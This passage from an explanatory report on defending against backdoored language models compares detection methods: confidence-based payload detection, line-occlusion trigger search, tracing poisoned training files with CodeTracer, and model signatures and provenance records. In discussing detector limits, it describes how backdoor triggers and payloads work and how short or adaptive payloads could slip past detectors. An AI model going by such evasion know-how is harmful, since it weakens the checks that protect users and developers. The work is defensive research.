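The confidence comes from repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains on them three times, the model sees the payload

10,000 × 0.1 × 3 = 3,000 times

but sees each clean example only three times.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and three datasets. When the payload was a fixed command, it detected an average of 94% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. It wrongly flagged 1.4% to 18.6% of clean outputs. It increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. It needs only the top token probabilities, which some online services provide, so customers without the weights could sometimes use it.

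The false alarms may be a bigger problem for code than these figures suggest. On ordinary chat, the average false-positive rate was 3.8% to 6.0%, but the researchers limited each answer to 50 tokens. A program of 1,000 tokens is as long as 20 such answers. If each stretch of 50 tokens had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the whole program would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

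Code also contains many standard phrases that a clean model can predict with great confidence, which could make the rate higher still.

ConfGuard is best suited to long, fixed payloads. It could be useful for agents, because the harness can hold a tool call until the model has finished writing it, so an alarm would come before the command ran. But the Lazarus payloads were only about six or seven tokens long, so ConfGuard could miss one unless the model assigned similarly high probabilities to the tokens around it. A shorter window would help but would cause more false alarms. A phishing filter's one-word verdict is too short for ConfGuard to measure, and a flaw that the model adapts to each program may not produce a long enough run of high-probability tokens.

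### Removing parts of the input

An older method looks for the trigger instead of the payload. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, removed one line of a program at a time and gave the rest to the model. If P(x) is the model's score for its verdict on the full program x, the effect of line i is

dᵢ = |P(x) − P(x without line i)|

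If removing one line reverses the verdict and changes the score far more than removing most other lines, it may be the trigger. A person then checks whether that line has any purpose in the program.

They tested five small models, with 110 to 256 million weights, that classified code as defective or not, or classified two pieces of code as doing the same thing or not. The triggers were single lines of dead code. The method detected nearly all of the triggered inputs and identified the correct line in 98% of cases on average. However, it also flagged about 55% of clean inputs in the defect task and 75% in the comparison task, because a single line in clean code can also determine the model's output. In the defect task, 39% of the false alarms pointed to a line containing only a curly brace, probably because removing a brace breaks the program.

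Removing part of the input to see whether the output changes suits models that give a short verdict, so it might work better for email than for code generation. A company could run each message through its filter twice, once with the sender's domain and once without. If removing the domain changed the verdict from "safe" to "phishing", that would be suspicious, but it could also happen in a clean filter when a known supplier's domain is good evidence that a message is safe. With a code generator, removing a line changes the output even without a backdoor, and a trigger such as "this file belongs to the Linux kernel" may be spread over the whole file.

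### Tracing a bad completion to its training data

If a user reports a sabotaged completion, the developer will want to know which training examples caused it. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer to find them in July 2026. It needs the user's prompt, the model's completion and the fine-tuning data, but not a record of the training process, which developers rarely keep.

In the first step, a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) reads the completion and writes a structured summary of the flaw. The summary describes the unsafe behaviour, restates it in a standard form that leaves out details such as variable names, and includes the harmful piece of code.

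CodeTracer then searches the training data for similar code. It divides each training file d into functions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ and uses a second, smaller model to turn each function into a list of numbers, f(dᵢ), that represents what the code does. It does the same with the harmful code c. The file's score is

H(c, d) = the highest similarity between f(c) and any f(dᵢ)

Each file's score is its highest value rather than its average, so that many good functions don't hide one bad one. In the final step, the language model compares each of the 500 highest-scoring files with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

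CodeTracer, a tool for tracing backdoored code completions to the poisoned files behind them, missed at most 3% of those files on average across eight attacks and three kinds of flaw. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The main tests searched 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones (140 for one attack), although Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* says the poisoned files were hidden among all 1,080,606 Python files that Gao and colleagues collected from popular GitHub projects. With 8 million clean files, CodeTracer missed no more than 2%. Ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100%, though several were built for different problems, such as finding which agent in a group made a mistake.

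After the researchers removed the files that CodeTracer had flagged, the attacks' success rate fell from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. Deleting a file doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it, so a developer would also have to fine-tune the model again from a clean copy.

CodeTracer is less precise than its false-positive rate suggests. It wrongly flagged 25 to 72 of the 80,000 clean files, which is less than 0.1%, but 56% to 78% of all the files it flagged were clean. The false-positive rate is low largely because the second step had already excluded nearly all of the clean files. In the tests with 20 planted files, about 480 clean files could reach the final step, and the language model flagged 5% to 15% of them.

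A likely reason, according to Help Net Security, is that all three flaws are common in code written by honest programmers. The flaws were building web pages in an unsafe way, turning off the check that a website is genuine, and making a network service reachable from every connection. CodeTracer looks for files with the same flaw, so it can flag an honest programmer's mistake as well as an attacker's file. Removing a few dozen such files would do little harm and might even improve the model, but accusing the people who wrote them would be a serious mistake. Gao and colleagues describe the problem as finding out "who planted the bug", but their method finds files, so a developer would need other evidence, such as account records, to identify a person.

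Help Net Security also questions the method's reliance on one family of language models, since GPT-4.1 both writes the summary and judges the files. In the paper, CodeTracer did about as well with Llama 3.1 70B on one kind of flaw, which partly addresses this concern. Two attacks designed to defeat CodeTracer raised its miss rate to 5% at most. The backdoored models were from the old CodeGen family, but this matters less because CodeTracer does not examine their weights.

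Tracing can begin only after someone has recognised the completion as malicious and reported it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could file a false report to cast suspicion on innocent files, and they suggest that a person verify reports first. CodeTracer can't trace BadSeek's script or a Lazarus command to a poisoned example, because neither attack used poisoned examples. For a phishing filter, there is no unsafe logic to search for, but a developer could search the training mail for the sender's domain and check the labels.

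### What a signature proves

A developer signs a checkpoint by using a secret key to produce a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against their copy of the file. If the signature is valid, the file hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it.

The signature doesn't prove that the model was clean. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would sign the backdoored model in good faith. Like a recorded hash, a signature can't reveal changes an insider made beforehand. The customer also needs to know who owns the signing key. Mithril Security could have given its altered model a valid signature under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". A signature on a base model doesn't cover an adapter, or a compressed copy that someone else made.

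A provenance record gives a model's history, including the base model and data its maker used and the changes they made. A signature can show who wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. Zeng and colleagues advise buyers to ask for the declared base model, a list of modifications and evidence of any audit, and warn that a model's popularity is not evidence of safety. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update. This can show that the record is wrong, for example if it lists a small change to one layer but the whole model has changed.

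If a company logs the hash of the model behind each output, it can also use these records after an incident to find every system that used the same file and every patch or email verdict that the file produced. The company should save prompts and tool outputs as well, because the clean-weights test described earlier depends on them.
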